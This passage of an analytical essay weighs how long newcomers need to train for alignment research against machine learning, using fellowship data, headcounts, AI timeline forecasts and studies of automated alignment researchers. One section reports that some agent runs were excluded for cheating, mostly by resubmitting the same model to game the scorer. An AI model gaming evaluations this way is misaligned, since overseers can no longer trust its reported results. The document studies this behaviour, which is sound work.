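| 8 | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% |
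| 10 | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% |

The share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% through round 9, contrary to the written conclusion that applicants are slowly becoming less qualified on paper. Only round 10 shows a fall, and the percentages for that round add up to about 75%, so about a quarter of the applicants are missing from the figures. If at least four in five of those applicants were at doctoral level, the share did not fall.

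Even the rise up to round 9 is weak evidence that people need longer training. Doctoral students may have become more interested in alignment as the field became better known and better paid. Applicants also differ from the people who get in. MATS reported that 10% of the 63 participants in winter 2023–24 had a PhD and 48% were still studying for a degree of some kind, so a doctorate was evidently not required.

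Some people get into MATS with very little relevant training. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, a fellow accepted for autumn 2026 says they had no machine-learning experience on their résumé when they applied. One case can't show how common this is, but it shows that mentors sometimes accept beginners.

### How long newcomers need

Advice on training times depends on what newcomers are training for. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has advised people to spend no more than about a month on the basics before trying small projects of their own. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* estimates that getting near the frontier takes six months to a year. A person could follow Nanda's advice and still need a year to find something experts did not already know.

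According to MATS, about 75% of its fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months after the first 12 weeks. They therefore spend about 9 to 15 months in the programme, though it is usually described as a 12-week fellowship. MATS expects fellows to work with a lot of independence by the time they reach the extension. In the 2023–24 winter round, mentors thought that 77% of the participants they evaluated could produce a paper for a top conference within a year.

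None of these figures include earlier training. The arrival dates on arXiv also leave it out, and most newcomers there had published before. To compare the two fields, researchers would have to measure training time from the same starting point in both.

Publication records show how soon fellows publish. The figures in the table come from *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which is also part of the selection analysis. That source lists the groups within each round separately, and the table adds them together.

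| Round | Fellows tracked | Fellows with a publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 33 | 65% |
| 6 | 75 | 57 | 76% |
| 7 | 73 | 56 | 77% |
| 8 | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| 9 | 87 | 12 | 14% |

Fellows from round 9 had had only about six months to publish, while those from round 6 had had about two years. The low figure for round 9 in the table is therefore not evidence that publishing became harder for newcomers, though it doesn't rule that out either. Suppose nobody can publish in the first four months, because papers take time to write, and that each month after that, a constant share of the fellows who haven't yet published do so, bringing the total to 76% after two years. About 13% would then have published after six months, almost exactly the share in round 9. A fair comparison would use the share of fellows in each round who had published within, say, 12 months.

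When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 68% of the 72 people who answered had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. These were not necessarily their first publications. A researcher can put a post online the day it is finished, while a conference paper has to wait for reviewers. Counting posts in alignment but papers in machine learning would therefore make entry into alignment look faster, even if training took equally long in both fields.

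Mentoring seems to help some people publish sooner. In the same survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. One respondent wrote that the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". This supports Kidd's view that mentors know a lot that newcomers would struggle to find in writing. However, fewer than half of the alumni answered the survey, and those who had done well may have been more willing to respond.

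A later MATS survey, from 2025, asked what alumni had gained. Better research or technical skills received 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, and professional connections 24. According to the written conclusions, connections and credentials dominated, but skills rank first in the table. If a good résumé helps people enter the field almost as much as new skills do, then the time until a newcomer's first job partly reflects how long it takes to convince an employer. That delay would remain however quickly the newcomer learned.

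### Does earlier experience help?

If alignment researchers have a lot to learn, applicants who already know more should do better. The selection analysis tested several versions of this idea on small samples and found mixed results.

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared participants' applications with mentors' ratings of them during the programme. The features included education, a coding test and the number of topics in which the applicant had some background. These features explained 8% of the variation in ratings in round 7, 34% in round 8 and 26% in round 9. The accompanying text gives the figure as under 25% in every round, which is wrong for rounds 8 and 9.

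The true figures may be even lower, because a statistical model with many features will always fit some chance patterns. With nine features and 55 people, roughly as in round 9, random numbers would explain about 17% of the variation on average. No feature was a strong predictor in all three rounds, and the coding test contributed little or nothing.

Later publication was somewhat easier to predict. Given one fellow who went on to publish and one who did not, the model scored the first higher 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the round, compared with 50% for guessing. But the analysis tested the model on the same fellows used to build it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. In rounds 8 and 9, the best single predictor was whether the applicant had published before. This could mean that experience helps, or that people who like to publish keep doing so.

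*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that in round 10, mentors were no more likely to choose applicants with more machine-learning engineering experience, after adjusting for their other scores. The overall application score was also almost unrelated to how 87 applicants did on a take-home test designed by Anthropic. The correlation was 0.05, with a plausible range of −0.17 to 0.26, so there might still be a weak relationship.

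Application forms may miss relevant abilities. The central screening turned down 14 people who had trained with Nanda, but mentors still ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's own selection process. Fourteen people are too few to show whether he had seen abilities that the form did not capture or preferred people he already knew.

Time spent on AI safety predicted selection for MATS less well than a score for how closely an applicant's view of what would make AI safe fitted the programme's mission. But *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among those who reached the last stage for experimental research, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, even though the two groups' average application scores were nearly the same by then.

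Returning applicants may have spent the months between applications learning things that the score did not measure. That would be good evidence of a burden, because it would show that study makes people more useful. But people who reapply may have come close the first time, and some mentors may recognise their names. The records don't include which round they had applied to before or how far they got, so the analysis couldn't separate these explanations.

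None of this shows that alignment researchers need no preparation. Mentors rated only people who had been admitted, and those admitted with little training have usually impressed somebody in another way, which hides part of the benefit of training. Mentors can also give beginners projects that require only what the beginners already know, so ratings might be similar even if better-prepared fellows could have taken on a wider range of problems.

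### Specialisation in safety research

Mentors in different parts of alignment want different skills. In the MATS selection analysis, interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and relevant research experience, while mentors working on controlling or overseeing AI systems favoured software engineering and the ability to work with others. This suggests that newcomers can enter one part of the field without preparing for the rest, as we would expect where people specialise. Machine learning surely has similar divisions, so this alone doesn't show that alignment is more specialised.

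*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides the largest set of relevant publications. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Their safety category includes making models robust and keeping powerful systems under control, so it is wider than alignment research. Their ethics category includes fairness and accountability.

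About 83% of collaborations in the data were between people in the same camp, safety or ethics. Only 17% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with an average of 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

The 83% is probably too high, because Roytburg and Miller labelled people by the papers they had written. Two people who wrote all their papers together must get the same label. The method therefore builds in some agreement between co-authors, and shuffling the labels does not remove it. A better test would label each co-author in a pair using only the papers they wrote without the other.

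Even if the division is real, a burden of knowledge may not be the cause. Some ethics researchers think worries about human extinction distract from harm AI is already doing, and some safety researchers find the ethicists' proposals too vague to build into a model. People who disagree about what matters will rarely write papers together, even if they could learn each other's methods quickly. Roytburg and Miller also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether researchers in, for example, computer vision and robotics are equally divided.

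They did not report team size, but their data let us estimate a minimum average. They found 20,690 authors, of whom 4,564 had written at least two of the papers. Counting two papers for each of those 4,564 and one for everyone else gives 25,254 author credits, or 3.9 per paper. The real average must be higher, since some people wrote more than two. Safety and ethics papers at these conferences therefore do not have unusually small teams, even though the research leaders whom Soares describes each pursued a separate approach. His examples come from theoretical work, much of which appears on forums, so both observations could be right.

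The 78% of authors who appear only once are harder to interpret. Some may be students who soon left research. Others may be machine-learning researchers who wrote one safety paper and returned to their usual work, which would suggest that moving between the fields is easy. Telling these groups apart would require looking up what else they had published.

### A direct comparison

The two fields look like this side by side:

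| | Machine learning | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Entry time | No direct measure; two-thirds of computer science authors on arXiv in 2025 had arrived since 2022 | Advice ranges from a month, to start small projects, to a year, to get near the frontier |
| Team size | Averages between 4.5 and 5.6 authors in recent years | At least 3.9 authors for safety and ethics papers together |
| Specialisation | Authors change topic at similar rates in five subfields | Mentors want different skills; no measure of how often authors change topic |
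| Age at first notable work | Not measured | Not measured; only participants' degrees |

Only the row on team size has the same kind of numbers in both columns, and even those aren't enough to determine which field has larger teams. A better comparison would match each alignment paper with another machine-learning paper from the same conference and year, since papers from the same conference follow similar authorship customs. The 2,874 papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as purely about safety would be a good starting point, once those on subjects outside alignment were removed. The matched papers should also come from the same kind of employer and use similar methods, so that a proof isn't compared with a large experiment. Papers that advance both alignment and capabilities would need a separate group.

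Team size would be the easiest thing to measure. If author counts vary as much as they do in university papers, about 740 papers from each field would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half an author. Author counts in company papers vary so much that the same test would need about 36,000 papers from each field. For those, it would be better to compare medians or cap author counts at 20.

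Papers don't give birth dates, so researchers could use career age instead of age. They could count the years from an author's first publication in any subject to their first lead-author paper in alignment or machine learning, and should then repeat the count from the author's first publication in computer science. If alignment researchers took longer by the first count but not the second, the likely reason would be that more of them had come from other subjects.

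For specialisation, Li, Jin and colleagues have a measure of how often authors change topic. They compare the mix of subjects in an author's papers in one period with the mix in the next, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Here p is the share of the author's papers on a topic in the earlier period, q is the share in the later period, and m is the average of the two. The sums run over all topics. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the shares stay the same and 1 if the author moves to entirely new topics. An author who wrote only about language models and then divides their papers equally between language models and robotics scores 0.31.

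Li, Jin and colleagues applied this to the 3,000 most productive authors in each of five AI subfields and found medians between 0.25 and 0.30 in all five. Their topics are too broad for alignment because most alignment papers would fall under artificial intelligence, so a researcher who moved from interpretability to debate would seem not to have moved. The comparison would need narrower topics of about equal breadth in both fields. This is difficult because dividing one field more finely than the other would make researchers in that field appear to move more.

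If alignment has the heavier burden of knowledge, its papers should have more authors, and those authors should change topic less often. Career age could still be about the same in both fields, because Jones's model predicts similar training time across fields. If alignment teams are smaller and their authors change topic more often, that would suggest alignment has the lighter burden. If teams are smaller but their authors seldom change topic, the burden could still be heavy, provided the authors have kept to narrow problems.

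A single comparison would show only which field has the heavier burden today. To see which burden is growing faster, researchers would have to repeat the comparison for each year and track the gap, much as Agrawal and colleagues did for subfields of mathematics. Papers from 2020 to 2025 might cover too short a period, because differences in mathematics took about eight years to become clear.

A study of conference papers would also miss the forum posts through which many people enter alignment, the unpublished work of companies, and everyone who gave up before publishing. If a heavy burden of knowledge mainly makes people give up, those who remain could appear to have entered quickly. To help account for the people who gave up, researchers could use MATS's records to follow its rejected applicants for several years, along with people who applied to similar programmes in other parts of machine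 learning.

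## How much a longer training time would cost alignment research

Nobody has measured how long it takes to enter each field from the same starting point, but we can still work out how much a difference would matter. The illustrations below use invented training times with real headcounts and forecasts.

### The trained share of a growing field

Suppose a field doubles in size every d years, entry takes t years, and nobody leaves. Everyone who has finished training by today had already joined t years ago, when the field was smaller. The share of its people who have finished training is therefore

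trained share = 2^(−t/d)

If the field doubles every three years and training takes three years, half of its people are still learning.

Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety at about 300. In 2025 he counted about 600, so the number doubled in three years. Nobody has made a similar count for capabilities research. The number of people posting computer science papers on arXiv nearly doubled in the four years from 2021 to 2025, but that covers every branch of computer science. Figures from Li and colleagues imply faster growth in eight AI-related categories, such as machine learning and robotics, where the number of authors doubled every 2.35 years between about 2011 and 2024.

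| | Doubling time | Trained share if entry takes 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 3 years | 79% | 50% | 31% |
| All computer science authors | 4 years | 84% | 59% | 42% |
| Authors in AI-related categories | 2.35 years | 74% | 41% | 23% |

If capabilities research grows like computer science as a whole, then for any given training time a smaller share of researchers is trained in alignment than in capabilities, but the reverse is true if it grows like the AI-related categories. The long-run growth rate for AI may be too high for recent years, since computer science as a whole has slowed from doubling every 3.4 years. Growth rates alone therefore don't show that either field is worse off.

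Training time makes a bigger difference. If entry to technical safety took three years instead of one, the field would have 37% fewer trained people. It would still grow just as fast, but its trained workforce would always be two years behind where it could have been.

The formula overestimates the share of trained researchers in fields that people often leave. If computer scientists needed four years of training, half of the 2025 authors would count as trained under the formula, but so many authors stop posting that only about a third had posted before 2022. Alignment may lose fewer people. MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, though people who complete a selective fellowship are more likely to stay than most.

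### How reliable are the headcounts?

McAleese guessed each organisation's numbers from its website, LinkedIn and its output. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI told him it had about 18 technical staff working on safety, not the 10 he had listed. He also left out many people who work on safety at universities or in companies that don't describe themselves as safety organisations.

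If the counts missed the same proportion of people every year, the doubling time would not change, but if the earlier count missed a larger proportion, the doubling time would be longer. If the true figure for 2022 was 400 and the figure for 2025 is right, 67% of people would be trained in 2025 rather than 50%, assuming training takes three years.

In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but his 2025 model gives more than 100. The newer model assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded, and McAleese agreed with a critic that this made his figure for 2015 too high. The assumption also makes growth look slower, at 21% a year compared with 28% in the 2022 model. The choice of growth rate matters little here. If training takes three years, 56% of researchers are trained at the slower rate and 48% at the faster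 one.

There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gives a rough estimate for the leading AI companies. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. McAleese's 2025 list has only 85 people at the first three companies, and xAI reportedly has two or three. The companies may have hired quickly, but Olson probably also used a wider definition of safety work. Using her count to extend his would make the field appear to grow far faster than it has.

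### How much time is left

If alignment researchers have three years left before AI can replace them, a newcomer who needs one year of training can contribute for two years, and one who needs two and a half years can contribute for six months. Recent forecasts of the time left range from about a year to more than two decades.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. A company that had one would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best in the world without any AI. In November, all the authors thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slowed development. Their separate methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They were influenced most by evidence from METR, which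 evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

These forecasts change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Three months later, they expected AI to replace researchers, which is harder than replacing programmers, before the date Kokotajlo had given in spring for programmers.

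OpenAI's target is slightly later. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* that the company hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The date is the company's goal, and such a system might still need human colleagues.

At the other end, Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), describes a panel of experts and experienced forecasters who, in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The panel's AGI has to beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. AI could replace alignment researchers well before it met that standard. Such panels may also be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress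 and found that forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated AI most. AI experts had also underestimated progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast about 2050, but the results are a reason to take the earlier dates seriously.

Someone who started training in early December 2026 could contribute for the following times:

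| Deadline | Time left | If training takes 1 year | If training takes 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 13 months | 1 month | Nothing |
| End of March 2028 | 16 months | 4 months | Nothing |
| End of 2029 | 3 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| Mid-2050 | 23.5 years | 22.5 years | 21 years |

The extra 18 months of training removes 75% of a newcomer's contribution if the deadline is three years away, but only 7% if it is in 2050. Newcomers who need more training also gain proportionally more from a delay in AI development. If the deadline moved from three years away to four, a newcomer who needs one year of training would contribute 50% more, and one who needs 2.5 years would contribute three times as much.

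Some training is optional, and people may choose it because it makes them more productive. In Jones's model, if ε is 2 and β is 0.5, studying for 2.5 years instead of one gives a researcher 58% more breadth and 26% more output a year. The longer training increases the researcher's total output before the deadline only if the deadline is more than about eight years away, or almost 35 years away if β is 0.1.

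### One newcomer and the whole field

When the deadline is short, long training is worse for each newcomer but can matter less to the field, because people who have already trained do most of the work before the deadline.

Suppose the technical safety field keeps doubling every three years, and anyone who joins from now on needs 2.5 years of training instead of the one year that current members need. Because of the longer training, the field would lose no trained working time over the next year, 15% over the next three years and 28% over the next ten.

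If entry had always taken 2.5 years, the field would have 29% fewer trained people at any time, and so 29% less trained working time before any deadline. A long-standing difference in training time between alignment and capabilities could therefore matter even if AI replaces researchers next year, whereas a new difference would hardly have time to matter.

These growth rates can't continue for decades. Doubling every three years would take technical safety from 600 people in 2025 to nearly 200,000 in 2050. As growth slows, the share of people who have finished training rises. If training takes three years, 90% of people in a field that doubles every 20 years have finished it.

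### People who do not fit the formula

Trainees also do useful research. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 75% of the fellows published results in some form, and conferences accepted 57% of those. Suppose a trainee produces a third as much as a trained researcher, which is about the ratio between newcomers and established authors on arXiv. With three years left, someone who trains for 2.5 years produces 43% less than someone who trains for one. If trainees produced nothing, the difference would be 75%.

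Supervising trainees offsets some of that gain. A field that doubles every three years has one trainee for each trained researcher if training takes three years, and about two if it takes five. If each trainee takes up a tenth of a trained researcher's time, then with five years of training, each trained researcher spends about a day a week on supervision.

Many newcomers already know much of what they need. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that 40% of the alumni who responded had a master's degree as their highest qualification and 20% had a PhD, though not necessarily in machine learning. An experienced machine-learning researcher who needed only three months of safety training could contribute for ten months before the end of 2027, while a newcomer who needed a year could contribute for one month. With a deadline that close, recruiting experienced researchers would help more than any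 likely improvement in how the field trains beginners.

There are many capabilities researchers to recruit. McAleese quotes Benjamin Todd's 2022 estimate of more than 100,000. If 1% of them switched, they would outnumber everyone McAleese counted in technical safety in 2025. McAleese thought the true number of capabilities researchers was far lower because he would count only people who push the state of the art forward, but even a tenth as many would be a large pool.

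This difference in size also limits the effect of faster training on the balance between the fields. Suppose there are 600 safety researchers and 100,000 capabilities researchers, the latter growing in number at the rate of computer science as a whole. If training takes three years in both fields, there are about 200 trained capabilities researchers for each trained safety researcher. Cutting safety training to one year lowers this to about 125. The imbalance matters less if serial work is the bottleneck, as in Soares's toy model.

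Averages would also be misleading if a few people did most of the important work. One comment on McAleese's 2022 estimates applies Price's law, a rule of thumb that the square root of the number of people in a field do half the work. In a field of 400, that would be 20 people, each producing as much as 19 of the others. If those 20 are already trained, longer training for newcomers means little lost work before a near deadline. If one of their successors is still a student, delaying that person loses as much work as delaying 19 others.

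McAleese used a different rule, Lotka's law, under which the number of people who publish X articles is

Y = C / X^n

where C is the number who publish one. He found that n = 2.3 fitted posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. For every 80 people with one post, there would be about 16 with two and six with three. If C doubles, so does the total number of posts, because the field gains prolific and occasional authors in the same proportion. Under Price's law, by contrast, a field has to become four times as large to have twice as many people in the group that does half the work.

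Computer science papers don't fit Price's law, which predicts that about 560 of the 309,000 people who posted on arXiv in 2025 would have written half of that year's papers. By Li and colleagues' figures, the 2,512 most productive authors wrote only about 11%, with credit for each paper split equally among its authors. Important results could still be more concentrated than papers. About 90% of those 2,512 authors had already posted in 2021, so newcomers rarely reach the top group within four years.

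### Growth over decades or a fixed delay

If alignment research has only a few years left, a fixed difference in training time matters much more than growth in the burden of knowledge. Jones and Brendel found that the age at first invention or first article rose by about 0.6 to 1.1 years per decade. At those rates, entry time would grow by two to four months in three years, and would take 14 to 25 years to grow by 18 months, the difference between the fast and slow newcomers in the table.

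A young field's burden could grow faster than that. If entering alignment research takes one year now and that time doubles every five years, it will take about six months longer in three years. This would be a serious loss for people who joined then, but it is only a third of the 18-month difference. By 2050, the same growth would raise entry time to about 26 years, so if the panel's forecast is right, a fast-growing burden would matter far more than a fixed delay. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there is too little time for growth in the burden or better training of beginners to change much, and people who already know enough will do most of the remaining human work.

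## What automated researchers have shown so far

AI systems might take over much of the research before many new people finish their training, and the burden of knowledge affects AI differently. Every person who enters a field has to learn it from the beginning, so if learning it takes a year, 600 people spend 600 person-years on it, and their successors have to do the same. A company trains a model once and can then run thousands of copies with the same knowledge. One copy can also read a field's recent papers within hours and write notes for the rest.

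In Jones's model, people specialise because each of them has to do all their own learning. All copies of an AI model share the same training, so it is worth training the model on a much wider range of subjects. Some of the burden remains, because an agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view while it works and has to choose what to look at. It also can't look up the knowledge that Kidd thinks alignment mentors have but haven't written down.

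AI could lighten the burden for people too. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 figure would have been about 29%. However, the scientists whose papers showed the most signs of AI-assisted writing already moved between fields more than others did before 2022. Experienced scientists also changed direction much more than junior ones, so the figures don't show that newcomers are getting started sooner.

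*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers from five disciplines and found few breaks from earlier trends. One exception was that computer science teams in Asia began to grow faster, whereas a lighter burden of knowledge should make teams smaller. The paper did not measure whether scientists moved into new fields, so both studies could be right.

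### Ten alignment failures, five agents each

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether AI can do alignment research. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and report alignment experiments with little human help. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models: sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in a document, seeking power, deception, hallucination, social bias, violating privacy, reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

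For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before testing it. Another model checked the code. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The rules forbade agents from using the test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

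The score for each benchmark, or standard test, was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

On one hallucination benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.577, so a method that raised this to 0.8 would close 53% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean. A method that closed 60%, 60% and 10% of the gap would get 33%, where an ordinary average would give 43%. If a method made no progress on one of the benchmarks, its combined score would be zero, regardless of its other results. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

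For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

### Agents against experienced researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

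Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost $128, plus the computing time to train the small models. A person who spent eight hours on an idea cost $1,200.

Human ideas did not help as starting points either. In 30 runs, the agents had to try a researcher's idea first, and they did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues also gave each of the five agents a different human idea. These teams started with a wider range of methods, but lost that variety within about 20 attempts and did no better than teams without human ideas.

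For this kind of task, the researchers' experience seems to have given them little that the agents lacked. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

But all the agents had read the human literature. When Chen and colleagues left out the literature survey in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Stopping the agents from reading one another's results lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Cutting off their internet access made no detectable difference. These figures come from single runs, so chance could explain the differences, but they suggest that accumulated knowledge helps AI researchers as well as human ones and that agents can pass it on easily.

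### How much the agents' win proves

Chen and colleagues do not treat this comparison as a direct contest, because the agents learned from every result while the people could not test and revise their ideas. A fairer contest would give each researcher 48 hours and the same chips and scoring program. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than the 28 they recruited.

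The agents' score is also the best of about 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the highest score would still be about eight points too high. The results on unseen benchmarks and larger models make it unlikely that the agents' gains were only luck, but their measured margin over the human ideas is probably too large. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 runs for cheating, mostly for resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

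The most important limit is that every failure the agents worked on already had benchmarks. When someone discovers a new kind of bad behaviour, they have to work out how to measure it before agents can start improving the score, and one benchmark may not be enough. When agents worked on hidden instructions with a single benchmark, their winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second benchmark for the same failure, and it made the model worse on a third.

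In a trial closer to commercial practice, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% in an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had spent those hours trying to raise the model's score on that audit, so the comparison makes the agent's work look better than it was.

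### An earlier experiment with one problem

An experiment four months earlier had produced an even wider gap between agents and people. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents how to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

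PGR = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after it has learned from the weak teacher, and "best possible" is its accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means it is right 79.4% of the time.

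Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. They succeeded with many approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

The methods did not always work in other settings. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on programming problems. The second-best method did well on mathematics but worsened results on programming. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's commercial training system, any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

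Direction from people did help in this experiment. Agents that each started with a different vague hint, such as to use interpretability tools or to give some training examples more weight, progressed much faster than agents without hints, which soon settled on similar ideas. The hints may have helped by leading the agents to try different ideas rather than by giving them new information. By August, a stronger model and a shared literature survey might have made such help unnecessary. Variety also seems to have mattered less by then, since Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely a team explored and how well it scored.

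Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing the evaluations that score them.

### Deciding what to measure

In October, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026, *Aligning Autoresearch*) asked an agent to create a benchmark of ten tasks for AI research agents and improve it over ten rounds. The agent had to decide what to measure as well as how. Several models then attempted the tasks, and a low score meant the benchmark was hard. Since impossible tasks would also produce low scores, a separate set of AI judges rejected versions that were faulty or useless.

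People gave the agent different amounts of direction. The table shows how well Claude Opus 5, which took no part in building the benchmarks, did on the best version of each:

| What the benchmark tested | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own choice | None | 98.0 |
| Whether an author's reply answers a reviewer's criticism | One sentence | 83.1 |
| The same | Detailed plan and selected sources | 65.9 |
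| Whether a model avoids research ideas that have already failed | One sentence | 90.7 |
| The same | Detailed plan and selected sources | 84.4 |

Without direction, the agent produced a benchmark that was nearly useless for telling strong models apart. People could also rescue a stalled project. After five rounds on a benchmark about hidden faults in training code, the agent had almost stopped making progress. Li and colleagues then continued the project both with and without three human instructions about how to build the tasks. The agent's own model scored 64.2 on the best version built with the instructions and 88.1 on the best version built without them.

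The result without direction comes from one run on a subject the agent chose, so the subject may explain part of the difference. The selected sources may also have helped more than the plan did. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

These results are compatible with the August study, because people decided what to measure in that study before the agents started, whereas Meta's agent had to decide for itself. Agents may be good at finding a method once they have a score to improve, but worse at choosing the score. The two teams also used different models, so Meta's model may have been weaker. To test these explanations, somebody could ask Claude Opus 4.8 to build benchmarks for a newly discovered alignment failure, with and without human direction. Other agents could then use each set to develop training methods, and tests built by people would show which methods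 worked better.

Meta's agent could search the web, so a lack of published knowledge does not obviously explain why it needed help. It may have lacked unwritten knowledge about which questions are worth asking. Or it may have known enough but received feedback too weak to show reliably that it had chosen badly.

### Mathematics and its proof checker

AI proved several major results in mathematics in 2026. Mathematics has a heavy burden of knowledge, judging by the rising age of first-time authors and the effects of the Soviet results. If that burden held AI back as it does people, mathematics should have been one of the last fields where AI made important discoveries.

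In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of results from an unreleased model, with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code long, and the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the day after the announcement. As at Meta, a person helped choose the direction. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

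There is no version that people can read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take more than 34 years.

Mathematicians, including newcomers, can nevertheless build on the Riemann hypothesis now without learning the proof. No researcher can personally verify every result, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean eases this "trust bottleneck". Anyone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true still has much more to learn, though people can sometimes reduce that burden afterwards. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof, of a weaker statement, that human experts have managed to understand.

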